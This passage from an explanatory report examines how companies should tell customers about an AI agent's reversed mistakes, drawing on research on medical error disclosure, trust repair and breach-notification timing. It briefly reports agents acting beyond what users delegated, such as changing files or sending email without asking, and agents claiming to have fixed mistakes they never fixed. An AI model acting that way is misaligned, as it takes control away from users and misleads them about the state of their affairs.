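Hospitals also distinguish between telling the patient about an error and reporting it internally. Hammami and colleagues think hospitals should record near misses whether or not they tell the patient, since near misses happen more often than injuries and staff find them easier to report. A hospital that doesn't tell a patient, to avoid worrying them, can still learn from the mistake. Similarly, an honest reason for not notifying a user does not justify leaving the error out of the company's records.

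In interviews reported in *Perceptions of the general public and physicians regarding open disclosure in Korea*, doctors and members of the public agreed that severe harm should be disclosed. But some interviewees expected doctors to find minor harm less stressful to admit, and others suspected that doctors might hide severe cases. A company could likewise write promptly to 900 people whose orders are back to normal but stay quiet about the 20 who are owed money.

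### Telling thousands of patients about a tiny risk

Hospitals sometimes make the same mistake with many patients. A common example is failing to properly disinfect an endoscope, a tube for looking inside the body, between patients. Everyone examined with it may have been exposed to HIV or hepatitis, though the risk to each is often very low or uncertain. *Evaluating the implementation of a national disclosure policy for large-scale adverse events* explains that health organisations struggle to decide whether and how to tell patients when no infections are known. The US Veterans Health Administration requires its staff to notify patients of such events.

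A hypothetical example shows why the decision is hard. Suppose 10,000 patients each have a one in 100,000 chance of infection. There is about a 90% chance that none of them is infected. If they all take a test that gives a false positive once in 1,000 times, about ten healthy people will spend days believing they may have a serious disease, and thousands of others will worry while they wait for results.

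The reason to tell them is the remaining 10%. The hospital can't identify infected patients from its records, so it needs people to come in for a test. A patient who doesn't know about the exposure may go without treatment and infect someone else. For the same reason, the veterans' policy aims to let each patient take any action their health requires. Its other aim is to be open and keep patients' trust.

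The same reasoning applies to the shop's 900 restored orders. But the shop has a weaker reason to alarm people, because the harm at stake is a duplicate purchase and not the death of a few patients. It also has less reason to fear alarming them, since checking for a duplicate order takes a customer a minute and doesn't require anything like a blood test.

A hospital that writes to exposed patients should describe the risk accurately and say what it doesn't yet know, which is easy to leave out. "We have found no infections" is much less reassuring if the hospital hasn't tested anyone. The same is true of "We are not aware of any problems with your order" if the shop has checked only its own database.

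### What carries over to a company writing to strangers

The link between admitting a mistake and compensating for it carries over best from medicine, because it doesn't depend on affection for the organisation. A customer who has lost money through an agent's error wants it back, and will be less inclined to complain if the refund comes with the explanation. Compensation is also easier for a shop than for a hospital because the amounts are smaller. If each overdraft fee is $35, the shop can refund all 20 for $700, which would cover little of a lawyer's time. A frank notice is riskier for a company that has overcharged a million people, because lawyers can combine many small claims into one case.

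The evidence from apology laws is also a warning for companies that use AI agents. Agents' mistakes, like overlooked symptoms, are often hard for outsiders to see, so notices will probably lead to some claims that silence would have prevented. Many of those claims will be justified, and a company that counts them only as a cost of disclosure ignores the losses its customers would otherwise have borne.

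The findings on trust are less certain to apply. A doctor who admits an error can usually answer questions, notice that the patient is upset and arrange to talk again, none of which happens in an email to 1,000 customers. Patients may also depend on the same hospital for years, which gives both sides a reason to repair the relationship, while a shopper can easily buy from someone else. But patients sometimes leave too. In Massachusetts figures that Sokol-Hessner presents, 57% of people who had experienced an error three to six years earlier were avoiding the doctor and the facility involved.

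An existing relationship may matter less than doctors assume. In the video experiment with 407 viewers, what the doctor disclosed affected how people responded, but mentioning a good past relationship had no clear effect. This is encouraging for a company that has no existing relationship with its users. However, the viewers were judging a doctor they could see, and none of them had actually been harmed.

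People who never chose to deal with the company are even less like the patients in these studies. The gym member who lost a waiting-list place to a stranger's agent had no trusted adviser to explain what had happened. The closest medical equivalent is probably someone who gets a letter about a badly cleaned endoscope from a hospital they visited once. Researchers have studied such letters much less than conversations between doctors and their own patients.

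## How people respond when a service or an AI system admits a mistake

Research on algorithms and customer service supports opposite predictions about how customers would react to learning of an AI agent's mistake. In forecasting experiments, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than a person. Studies of hotels, restaurants and other services suggest that a well-handled problem can leave customers more satisfied than if nothing had gone wrong. A shop that tells customers it reversed an AI agent's mistaken cancellation might therefore lose their confidence or gain their goodwill.

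### Losing confidence in an algorithm

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with nearly 2,400 people in total. The task was to forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to stake a cash bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. In four of the experiments, they were randomly assigned to see the model's results, the human's, both or neither before choosing.

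The model was more accurate in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of those who saw both the model's and the human's results, 83% had seen the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first experiment, people who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen the model's results. People's confidence in themselves was 2.70 without seeing their own results and 2.47 after seeing them, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

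These participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts in a row, most of them somewhat wrong, and nobody corrected the errors or apologised for them. But a customer who receives a notice learns of one mistake that has already been fixed. The experiments therefore support the worry that learning of a mistake lowers people's trust in software, but they can't show how much of that trust returns when the mistake is fixed.

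*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and links some of the contrary results to studies in which participants had seen the algorithm err. A notice admitting a mistake could therefore lower trust that was high beforehand.

Giving people some control may limit the loss. In three later studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. For an agent, the equivalent might be a setting that makes it ask before acting. One user interviewed for *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, restricted an agent to read-only access after finding out that it had changed files on their computer. A notice that included such a setting might keep customers who would otherwise stop using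 the agent.

### Whether a good repair leaves customers happier

Marketing researchers use the term "service recovery paradox" for cases where customers are more satisfied after a failure and a strong repair than they would have been with no failure. *Service Recovery Paradox* (de Matos, Henrique and Rossi, 2007) pooled earlier tests of the idea. In the table, a positive correlation means that customers who received a strong repair gave higher scores than customers who had no problem.

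| Outcome | Samples | People | Pooled correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 18 | 7,502 | 0.125 | 0.017 |
| Intention to buy again | 12 | 7,788 | −0.072 | 0.068 |
| Recommending the company | 6 | 672 | −0.080 | 0.330 |
| Company's image | 2 | 762 | −0.084 | 0.556 |

Only satisfaction improved, and only slightly. The correlation was 0.125, which means that a random customer whose problem was fixed is more satisfied than a random customer who never had a problem about 57% of the time, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and the two groups are the same size. Intention to buy again may have fallen slightly. The researchers treat that result as no effect, but their 95% confidence interval, −0.143 to −0.002, just excludes zero.

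The gain in satisfaction also came almost entirely from hotels. The correlation was 0.495 across four hotel samples, 0.044 for restaurants and −0.057 for everything else. A hotel can move a guest to a better room and apologise in person, while an online shop can usually only send an email and perhaps a voucher.

de Matos and colleagues suggest that the paradox is more likely when the failure is minor, is the customer's first, seems unlikely to happen again and was largely outside the company's control. They had too few studies to test most of these conditions. A briefly cancelled order is minor, but customers may well expect software to repeat its mistakes, and the company chose to let the agent cancel orders.

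How far this research applies depends on what the customer already knows. The 20 customers with overdraft fees will probably notice that something went wrong, so the shop's choice is between a good repair and a poor one, and the good one is clearly better. Many of the 900 customers with restored orders noticed nothing. A notice would tell them that a purchase that seemed to go smoothly had failed and been repaired. Based on the table's comparison of smooth purchases with repaired failures, the shop shouldn't expect the notice to increase sales.

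### Apologising and denying

The best response to an accusation seems to depend on whether people suspect incompetence or dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 business students a video of a job interview with an accountant whose references said she had filed a tax return understating a client's income. In one version, she had allegedly done this because she didn't know the tax rules, and in the other, on purpose. She then either apologised and said it wouldn't happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

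Apologising generally worked better when the job candidate was accused of incompetence, and denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The difference was largest in the students' ratings of her integrity and smaller in their willingness to hire her or give her responsibility, with no clear difference in their ratings of her competence. The researchers' explanation is that people regard one poor piece of work as a possible lapse but treat one dishonest act as proof of bad character, so an apology for dishonesty confirms to them that the person has a bad character.

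In a second experiment, 444 students also read the result of an official investigation. The same pattern held, and students generally trusted the accountant less if the investigation contradicted her response, whether she was guilty and had denied the accusation or was innocent and had apologised. But if she had deliberately misfiled the return, lying about it barely reduced their trust on most measures.

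A company that has reversed an agent's action can't honestly deny the mistake. The result for innocent people who apologise is more useful when an action has been flagged but is still under review. If the shop apologises for wrongly cancelling an order and then finds that the customer had asked to cancel, it will have to retract the apology. Until the review ends, it can apologise for any delay instead.

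*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) reports two laboratory studies in which declining to comment was also a poor response to accusations about either competence or integrity, because it neither rebuts the charge nor promises improvement. The participants had already heard the accusation, so the studies support answering a customer who asks about a cancelled order, but they offer little guidance on whether to tell a customer who doesn't know about it.

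### Robots that keep making mistakes

Researchers tested similar responses with robots before language models became common in customer service. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 400 online participants worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that handed over ten boxes. In four of the five groups, the third, sixth and ninth boxes were wrong, and after each mistake the robot apologised, denied the error, promised to do better or said nothing, depending on the group. In the fifth group, the robot made no mistakes.

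Beforehand, participants had rated how much they thought the robot could have feelings and sensations. Each extra point on that scale was associated with a change in trust that was 0.44 points better after an apology and 0.32 points better after a denial, but with no difference after a promise. When the robot said nothing, the figure was 0.15, which could be chance. The researchers measured this belief rather than assigning it, so people who see feelings in robots may also differ in other ways.

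A company could take this as a reason to make its agent sound upset. Esterwood and Robert warn that encouraging people to see feelings in a robot may be deceptive, and that an effective apology can lead people to trust a machine that still can't do the job.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. In another experiment by the same researchers, robots responded to each of three mistakes with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these responses fully restored trust by the end, according to the University of Michigan. The experiment had 240 participants, according to Innovation Toronto's republished version of the announcement. In the warehouse experiment, by contrast, apologies and denials kept working after several mistakes among people who thought the robot could have feelings.

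Breaking a promise can damage trust more than the mistake it was meant to make up for. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing robot failures, cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair. A shop that hasn't found the cause of its wrongful cancellations should avoid writing "this won't happen again".

It is less clear whether a machine should accept the blame. The same paper cites experiments in which robots that apologised and took responsibility regained more trust than robots that denied responsibility. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which blaming outside causes worked best. It also reports that *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), a study in which a robot broke a promise during a competitive game, found that an apology can help when people put the failure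 down to incompetence. This agrees with the results for the accountant.

### Chatbots that correct themselves

More recent experiments use chatbots built on language models. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people scripted conversations in which a chatbot invented a reference, gave the wrong time for a booking or suggested stereotyped careers to a girl. Participants saw apologies in pairs and chose one from each pair. One kind was a bare "I'm sorry", another expressed sympathy and a third explained the mistake. After each apology, the chatbot corrected the mistake in the same way.

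In an experiment on chatbot apologies, people generally preferred an apology with an explanation, but they favoured one with sympathy after a mistake in careers advice and had no clear preference after the chatbot invented a reference. Every option included an apology, so the experiment doesn't show whether apologising is better than only correcting the mistake. The fictional user had also noticed each mistake before the chatbot admitted it.

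In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) study a situation closer to that of a customer who hasn't noticed the mistake. They had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about spinach or sleep. After more small talk, either Drew, a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the claim. The participants then rated Drew from 1 to 7.

| Who corrected the claim | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
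|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but Drew kept more trust when it made the correction itself than when someone else did. Some participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. The published statistics imply that the comparison covered only 102 of the 120 participants. The experiment also had no group that never learned of the error, so it doesn't show whether Drew lost less trust by correcting itself than it would have by staying silent.

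Sen and Lee cite an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues that did include agents that made no errors. People saw agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than the error-free ones. This resembles the service recovery paradox, and here too a higher rating may not lead people to use the agent again.

In the experiment most similar to a completed reversal, the mistake was a human's. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people planned a university timetable with a simulated adviser. In some versions, the adviser at first missed an invalid course, and then either the adviser or an AI system corrected the error. Every participant received a valid timetable.

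Participants had less trust in an adviser who had made an error, and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though the final result was correct and the error had done no lasting harm. The AI system gained no trust by catching the mistake. The shop's customers might react the same way to an order that arrives on time after being wrongly cancelled.

### Incompetence or overstepping

A chatbot that misstates a fact looks incompetent, but an agent that cancels an order may also look as if it has exceeded its authority, and reversing the action doesn't address that concern. Wang and colleagues call it a boundary violation when an agent does more than the user thought they had delegated.

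*Assistant or Actor* (2026), a small study of 20 students, suggests that permission matters a lot for trust. In one task, the agent sent an email without asking. In another, with higher stakes, it identified a file that the student could check before using. Trust was clearly lower after the email. All 20 students mentioned that the agent hadn't asked, and 18 wanted a preview.

The study attributes the reaction to the email being impossible to undo. But the email had also reached another person, and the agent had sent it without asking, so the design can't separate these causes. If students mainly minded not being asked, they might have been nearly as annoyed even if the agent had recalled the email before it was read.

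*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) provides some support for this reading. When two agents did equally good work, participants chose, 88.3% of the time, the one that respected the user's wishes about how much to intervene. An agent that returned to those limits after a lapse didn't necessarily regain trust.

The same reversed action can therefore look different depending on what the recipient learns. If the agent misread the returns policy, the customer will probably see incompetence and want to know whether the fault is fixed. If it acted without a required confirmation, the customer may want to know whether it can do so again. If the company knew for a month before telling anyone, the failure looks like dishonesty. Kim and colleagues found in their experiments that dishonesty was much harder to repair with an apology.

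In those experiments, the accountant's tax return was the same in every version, and only the alleged reason changed. The wording of a notice could have a similar effect. "Our system made an error" suggests incompetence, even if the error really happened because a manager removed the confirmation step to save time.

### Whether the agent or the company should do the telling

Drew's ratings support letting the agent admit its own mistake. But participants had first chatted with Drew about their lives and favourite food, and an agent that cancels a stranger's order has no such relationship with the customer. Higher trust can also be misplaced. Some agents in the *SecondChance* tests admitted mistakes they never fixed, and a customer who admired their honesty might have believed the problem was solved.

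The timetable experiment suggests that a company gains little by blaming its technology. Participants judged the human adviser they had dealt with, whether the AI system checked the work automatically or only when the adviser asked. The adviser had made the mistake, so the result doesn't show whom customers blame when the AI system makes the mistake and an employee corrects it. A shop should still expect customers to hold it responsible.

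*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) recommends both giving an explanation and acknowledging the mistake, but this is design advice and doesn't settle who should tell people. The agent could reasonably tell its user during the conversation, once the company's software has confirmed the reversal. The company could then write to everyone else and give the user a way to reach a person.

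### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to a notice that an AI agent's action has already been reversed. This gap matters because recipients will often first learn of the problem from such a notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different ways agents fail. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

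A shop could run a trial after a real batch of reversals. It would first contact everyone it knew had been harmed, then divide the remaining customers at random into three groups. One group would get only a line in their order history, another would also get a short message from the company, and the third would get the same message from the agent. The shop would record who bought again, who let the agent act for them again and who reported a problem the shop had missed. At the end, it would write to the first group too, so that they could report any harm it didn't know about.

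The trial would have to be large. If 60% of customers normally buy again within three months, the shop would need about 4,200 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of three percentage points. With 900 customers split between just two groups, it could reliably detect only a change of about nine points.

The harm from concealment is hard to measure in a field trial, because a shop would have to hide mistakes and wait for customers to find them. Researchers could measure it in a simulated shop where volunteers spend money provided for the study. An agent would cancel and then restore only some of the orders. For each of these, the researchers would randomly choose whether the volunteer received a notice, found the cancellation on a statement or never learned of it. In half of the notices, they could explain that the agent had misread a rule, and in the other half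 that it had acted without asking.

Volunteers who never learned of the cancellation would provide a baseline for trust. Comparing them with volunteers who received a notice would show how much trust a company loses by disclosing the cancellation, and comparing them with those who found out themselves would show how much it loses when a customer discovers the concealment. The company could then estimate how likely discovery must be before disclosure protects trust, instead of guessing that the threshold is one in five.

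## How soon to tell people, and how long the reaction lasts

A shop that tells customers about a wrongly cancelled order as soon as it restores the order lets them avoid buying the same thing twice, but it may not yet know why the agent cancelled the order or whether the parcel will be late. If it waits for the answers, some customers will already have acted on the cancellation, and others may suspect that the shop hoped they wouldn't notice. For the car rental firms that used PocketOS, a rough warning on Friday that bookings were missing would have been more useful than a full account on Monday, because the drivers came on Saturday.

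Most of the evidence on timing comes from data breaches. Companies can take months to disclose a breach because they have to investigate, work out the scale of the damage and coordinate internally, according to NTU (2026), a university in Singapore. The danger from a breach lasts longer than the danger from a reversed action. Nobody can retrieve copied data, so a late notice may still help a customer watch for fraud. A notice about a cancelled order loses its value much faster, because most of the trouble is over within days.

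### An announcement two months late

Muzatko and Bansal (2023), in *It pays to be forthcoming*, ran a survey experiment about a data breach at an online retailer. They randomly assigned people to see an announcement made either as soon as the retailer discovered the breach or two months later. They measured trust before the breach, after the announcement, and after the retailer offered identity theft protection and credit monitoring.

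Trust fell further when the announcement was late. The offer of protection restored some trust, but people who had seen the late announcement still ended up with less than those who had seen the prompt one. In an earlier study, *Consumer Skepticism as it Relates to E Commerce Data Breaches*, Muzatko and Bansal (2020) found that sceptical users lost more trust after a breach, especially when the company had been slow to announce it.

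These results are a good reason not to wait two months to announce bad news. They are little help in deciding whether a shop should write tonight or tomorrow afternoon, because the experiment didn't test delays of a few hours or days. It also didn't test prompt announcements that later turned out to be wrong, which is the main risk of writing early. The penalty for delay also depends on people learning that the company waited, and a company can leave the discovery date out of its notice.

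### What Facebook's notices did to trust

In 2015 a personality quiz on Facebook collected data from the 270,000 people who logged into it and from their friends, about 87 million records in all. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used the data for targeted advertising. Facebook found out late that year and banned the app, but didn't tell its users. Newspapers broke the story in March 2018, and on 9 April Facebook began telling users whether the app had taken their data.

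In *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, Schlackl, Pethig and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users just before those notices went out and again about two weeks later. Of the 380 people in the final sample, 104 had learned that they were victims and 276 that they were not. The researchers subtracted the change in one group's answers from the change in the other's. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as that month's news coverage.

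The comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Victims had more Facebook friends on average, because a single friend who took the quiz was enough to expose them. But the results were similar when the researchers matched victims with non-victims who had about as many friends.

| Measure (seven-point scale) | Change among non-victims | Change among victims | Difference |
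|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in Facebook | +0.01 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| Intention to keep using it | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Sense of belonging on it | +0.08 | −0.28 | −0.36 |
| Belief that it had broken its obligations | −0.46 | +0.12 | +0.58 |
| Feelings of violation | −0.42 | −0.01 | +0.41 |

The loss of trust was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Everyone in the study could already have heard about the scandal, so this is the extra effect of learning that one's own data was involved. The drop in intention to keep using Facebook disappeared when the researchers left out victims who had logged into the quiz themselves.

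In the last two rows, most of the difference comes from the non-victims, who felt less wronged after two weeks, while the victims felt much the same. The researchers suggest that the scandal had become less prominent by then. The non-victims may also have been relieved, because they had just learned that the app hadn't taken their data. If so, a company whose mistake is in the news has a reason to reassure unaffected customers too. It could set up a page where anyone can check whether they were affected, as Facebook did.

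In November 2018, about six months after the notices, 183 of the same people answered a third survey. By then, no measure showed a statistically significant difference between victims and non-victims, and the victims' trust had returned to its early April level. But early April was some weeks into the scandal, and the study did not measure trust before the scandal began.

The estimates are also rough, because only 52 victims were left in the sample. Victims' trust in Facebook had risen by 0.11 points relative to non-victims', but the data fit anything from a remaining loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.4. The two groups still differed by 0.31 points in their belief that Facebook had broken its obligations, more than half the difference at two weeks. This could be chance, but it could also mean that victims trusted Facebook as much as before while still thinking it had wronged them.

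### Forgiveness or resignation

Victims may have forgiven Facebook, or they may have seen no point in staying angry with a service they couldn't easily leave. Schlackl and colleagues explored this with 653 people who imagined belonging to a fictional social network, SocialNet. Some read that most of their friends were only on SocialNet and that they themselves had posted a lot there. Others read that their friends used several networks and that they themselves had posted little. Everyone then read the same breach notice, answered questions about it, and answered them again three or ten days later.

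People who were tied to SocialNet rated their trust in it 0.45 points higher than the others did from the start, but their feelings of violation didn't ease with time, and they continued to report more inner conflict. This doesn't fit the theory that people who can't leave gradually talk themselves into a better opinion of the company to ease the discomfort of using something they dislike. If that were happening, they should have softened most between the two surveys.

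By the second survey, it was the people who could leave who felt less violated and more willing to stay. The researchers think these people may have noticed themselves carrying on as usual and concluded that the breach hadn't bothered them much, though the experiment can't confirm this. Trust didn't clearly recover in either group. The six months were only part of a story given to some participants, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens over six real months.

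The researchers also interviewed 21 victims about a year after the notices, according to the study's online appendix. All but one intended to keep using Facebook. One interviewee said they would definitely leave if a competitor had even 30% of its users, which sounds like resignation. Another said the breach wasn't big enough to break their trust. Many of those who reported no lasting loss of trust had little trust to begin with.

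Spending data show a similar recovery. After a breach at an Indian food delivery platform, Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) found that digital payments fell by about 9% relative to cash, then returned to normal within three months. The breach hadn't exposed payment details, and few customers left the platform. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) compared a retailer's customers whose information had leaked with those whose information hadn't. Schlackl and colleagues put the resulting fall in spending at 32%. The drop was far larger than anything in their own results, but it was also short-lived.

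The retailer is probably a better guide for the shop than Facebook, because its customers could go to another store the same afternoon, while Facebook users who left had to leave their friends behind. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that customers will stay until their annoyance fades.

Still, if most of the reaction passes within months, fear of losing trust is a poor reason to hold back a notice that customers could use today. Nor does the finding excuse treating customers badly, since a customer whose anger has faded is still out of pocket for the overdraft fee. Hartmut Höhle, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Mannheim's *Study Shows How Facebook Users Affected by Data Breaches Reacted* (2026) that the results are not a "free pass" for companies. The study questions whether companies need compensation to win people back, since the affected Facebook users recovered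 without any, but argues that regulators may have to require it to protect people.

### Being first with the news

Researchers use the phrase "stealing thunder" for admitting a failing before someone else reveals it. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments on this with 1,573 students. In the main experiment, 201 students read about Brian, a politician and critic of corruption, whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor and then returned it. In some versions an oversight committee revealed this, and in others Brian did. In some versions Brian also explained why he was coming forward, or how an investigation by his team had found the donation.

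| Who revealed it, and what they added | Brian's trustworthiness (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| The committee | 3.76 |
| Brian | 4.75 |
| Brian, with his reasons for disclosing | 5.63 |
| Brian, with how his team found the problem | 5.73 |
| Brian, with both | 5.58 |

When the researchers pooled all six experiments, Brian still gained trust by speaking first, and he gained more by adding either explanation, but he gained nothing from giving both. The explanations didn't make him seem more competent, and some experiments didn't show the benefits when analysed alone.

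Brian's explanations are useful to a company because they added almost nothing about the offence itself. A shop that doesn't yet know why its agent cancelled an order can still say that an employee noticed an unusual number of cancellations. This gives the customer a reason to believe the shop was paying attention, without telling a fraudster which checks to avoid.

Being the first to disclose a problem doesn't always help. In three experiments reported in *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013), it protected companies that already had a poor reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. According to *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it worked when readers weren't explicitly aware that the message was trying to persuade them. A notice that praises the shop's honesty could therefore lose the advantage of disclosing first.

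Investors may react in the opposite way. *Do nonprofessional investors care about how and when data breaches are disclosed?* found that they judged a breached company more harshly when it disclosed the breach itself than when an outsider did, and most harshly when it did so after a long delay. Investors care about the share price and may take a company's announcement as a sign that the problem is serious. Customers have different interests, so this is only a weak argument against telling them.

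The earlier estimate that a shop should tell customers once the chance of discovery passes one in five assumed that a discovered concealment reduces trust five times as much as an admission. Suppose the gap of about one point between ratings of Brian after the committee's revelation and after his own also applied to the shop. The estimate would be right only if an admission lowered trust by a quarter of a point and a discovery by one and a quarter. If an admission lowered it by a full point, a discovery would lower it by two, and telling customers would preserve more trust than staying silent only when the chance of discovery was above one in two. Nobody rated Brian without hearing about the donation, so the experiment can't show which case is closer to the truth.

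The shop's system also automatically emailed some customers about the cancellation, and anyone who opened that email already knows. The shop can no longer be the first to tell them, but it can still contact them promptly.

### First statements that later prove wrong

An early notice is more likely to need correcting. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite interviews in which crisis communication professionals said they often avoid giving details early, because they may have to change them later. A company can reduce this problem by saying what it doesn't know.

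Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, tested this with 800 people. Participants read a fictional health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. In some versions, the authority expressed no doubt. In others, it said the finding was uncertain because few people had received the vaccine, because patients were hard to track, or for no stated reason. Participants then saw new evidence that the statement was wrong.

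People lost less trust in an authority if it had admitted uncertainty, according to *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Undark's interview with Dries. Explaining the uncertainty did no apparent harm. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 28 studies, found that expressing uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the studies individually found no effect. Together, these results suggest that admitting uncertainty usually does little harm to trust and protects an organisation that turns out to be wrong.

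The shop could therefore write that it has restored the order but doesn't yet know why the agent cancelled it. It would have less excuse for being uncertain about something it could easily check. Unlike a health authority, which has to wait for more patients, the shop can find out whether it has already sent a refund by looking at its payment records.

### Deadlines for breach notices

Data breach laws limit how long an organisation can wait to disclose a breach once it knows about it. The GDPR and HIPAA deadlines apply only to breaches that meet their thresholds. SoS-VO's *How Companies Time Data Leak Disclosures*, a summary on a site for security researchers, gives a range of 30 to 90 days for US state laws.

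| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The regulator | 72 hours after the organisation becomes aware of the breach |
| GDPR | Individuals at high risk | "Without undue delay", with no fixed number of days |
| HIPAA | Patients | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| US state laws | Mainly affected residents | 30 to 90 days, where the law sets a number |
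| US securities rules | Investors | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |

The shortest fixed deadlines are for telling regulators and investors, while a patient may wait two months to be told. This is partly because a regulator can use an incomplete report. The GDPR lets an organisation report to the regulator on the third day, before it has finished investigating, and send the missing details in stages. An affected person can also use an incomplete report if it tells them what to do in the meantime.

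None of the fixed limits would suit the shop. A customer who heard about the cancellation after 30 days would already have received the parcel or bought a replacement. "Without undue delay" adapts better to each case, because a delay that makes the notice useless is hard to defend. But a regulator would find it harder to enforce than a fixed limit. A rule for agents could instead tie the deadline to the next event that matters to the customer. Regulation E already does something similar. A bank that takes back a credit without five business days' warning must honour certain payments for five business days after it notifies the customer.

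Short deadlines could tempt companies to misstate when they discovered a problem. Lin and She (2025), in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*, looked for signs of this in 250 serious cybersecurity incidents between 2010 and 2021. They couldn't observe the true discovery dates, so they examined share sales by company insiders. Sales rose sharply in the ten days before the company's stated discovery date, then returned to normal. In about 24% of the incidents, insiders sold more than usual before that date, which suggests that some managers already knew about the incident.

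The pattern was stronger when the incident was severe and when the company was under more pressure to meet a deadline. It was weaker where internal controls were good or the risk of a lawsuit was high. Suspicious companies also tended to file near the end of the permitted period and to describe their repairs in more detail. They may have used the extra time to fix the problem, which would help customers, but customers would have been unprotected in the meantime.

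The evidence is indirect, since insiders can have other reasons to sell, and the researchers call it suggestive. It concerns the accuracy of one date and doesn't show that a deadline makes the rest of a notice worse. But the date matters to readers. After studying 445 breach notices sent in 2014, Bisogni concluded that consumers need to be told the dates of the breach and its detection if they are to react.

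An agent's mistake should be easier to date than a break-in, because the agent's log can show when it cancelled each order and when somebody flagged the cancellations. If the company kept the log, a regulator could compare it with the notice. But a company may feel less pressure to hurry when the fault is its own and no outsider is likely to reveal it. Jia, Pan and Shan analysed 19,255 incidents in *Timing and Scale of U.S. Data Breaches* and found that companies took about 79 days longer to report breaches caused by insiders than those caused by outsiders. The gap doesn't prove reluctance, because insider breaches may be harder to investigate.

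### A first notice at hour six

The shop could resolve much of the conflict by sending two notices and limiting the first to what it has checked. At hour six, it knows that the agent cancelled 1,000 orders by mistake, that it has reversed the cancellations, and that 20 customers have refunds on the way. It may not yet know which 80 of the other 980 orders will arrive late.

| Customers | What the shop can say at hour six | What has to wait |
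|---|---|---|
| 980 with restored orders | The order is back, there is no need to buy again, and the delivery date may change | A new delivery date for the 80 whose parcels will be late |
| 20 with refunds on the way | The refund may take over a week, and the shop will need to charge again once it arrives | The amount and date of the new charge, sent several days ahead |

The first notice should also say how to cancel the restored order, since some customers will already have bought a replacement. For the 20 customers who received refunds, this notice can prevent the overdraft fees if the shop postpones the new charge as promised. If the shop charged them immediately and sent a fuller notice the next day, it could only apologise for the fees.

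The shop should wait before saying several other things. It can't yet explain the cause or promise that the mistake won't recur, and it shouldn't say that nobody lost money. It should also be careful about stating a total, because a search of the logs might turn up another 40 cancelled orders.

The extra message has a modest cost. If all 980 customers spend a minute on a second notice that the shop could have avoided by waiting a day, that takes about $327 of their time at $20 an hour. If a duplicate purchase costs a customer $80, the early notice is worth sending as long as it prevents at least five of them. If the shop sends the second notice only to the 100 customers with late parcels or new charges, the reading cost falls to about $33, and preventing a single duplicate covers it.

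For the other 900, the shop can post the cause on a web page and link to it from the first notice. It should promise to write again only if customers need to do something. If it promised everyone an update and then found nothing worth reporting, it would have to send 900 pointless messages or break its promise. But a correction always justifies a second message. For example, a customer who was told that their order was safe needs to know if the warehouse has since run out of stock.

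### Before the review ends

The shop could have written even earlier. In the version of the example where an employee flags the cancellations at hour four, the shop suspects a mistake for two hours before confirming it. A message during that time would help customers who are about to buy elsewhere, but would needlessly bother any who had really asked to cancel.

Let *w* be the chance that the flagged action is a mistake, *s* the amount the customer saves, if it is a mistake, by hearing now instead of after the review, and *f* the cost of a false alarm. Telling the customer early is worthwhile if *ws* is greater than (1 − *w*)*f*, which means *w* is greater than *f*/(*s* + *f*). Suppose there is a 5% chance that a customer will make an $80 duplicate purchase during the review, so *s* is $4, and that the time and worry caused by a false alarm are valued at 50 cents. The shop should then tell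 the customer early if the chance of a mistake is above about 11%.

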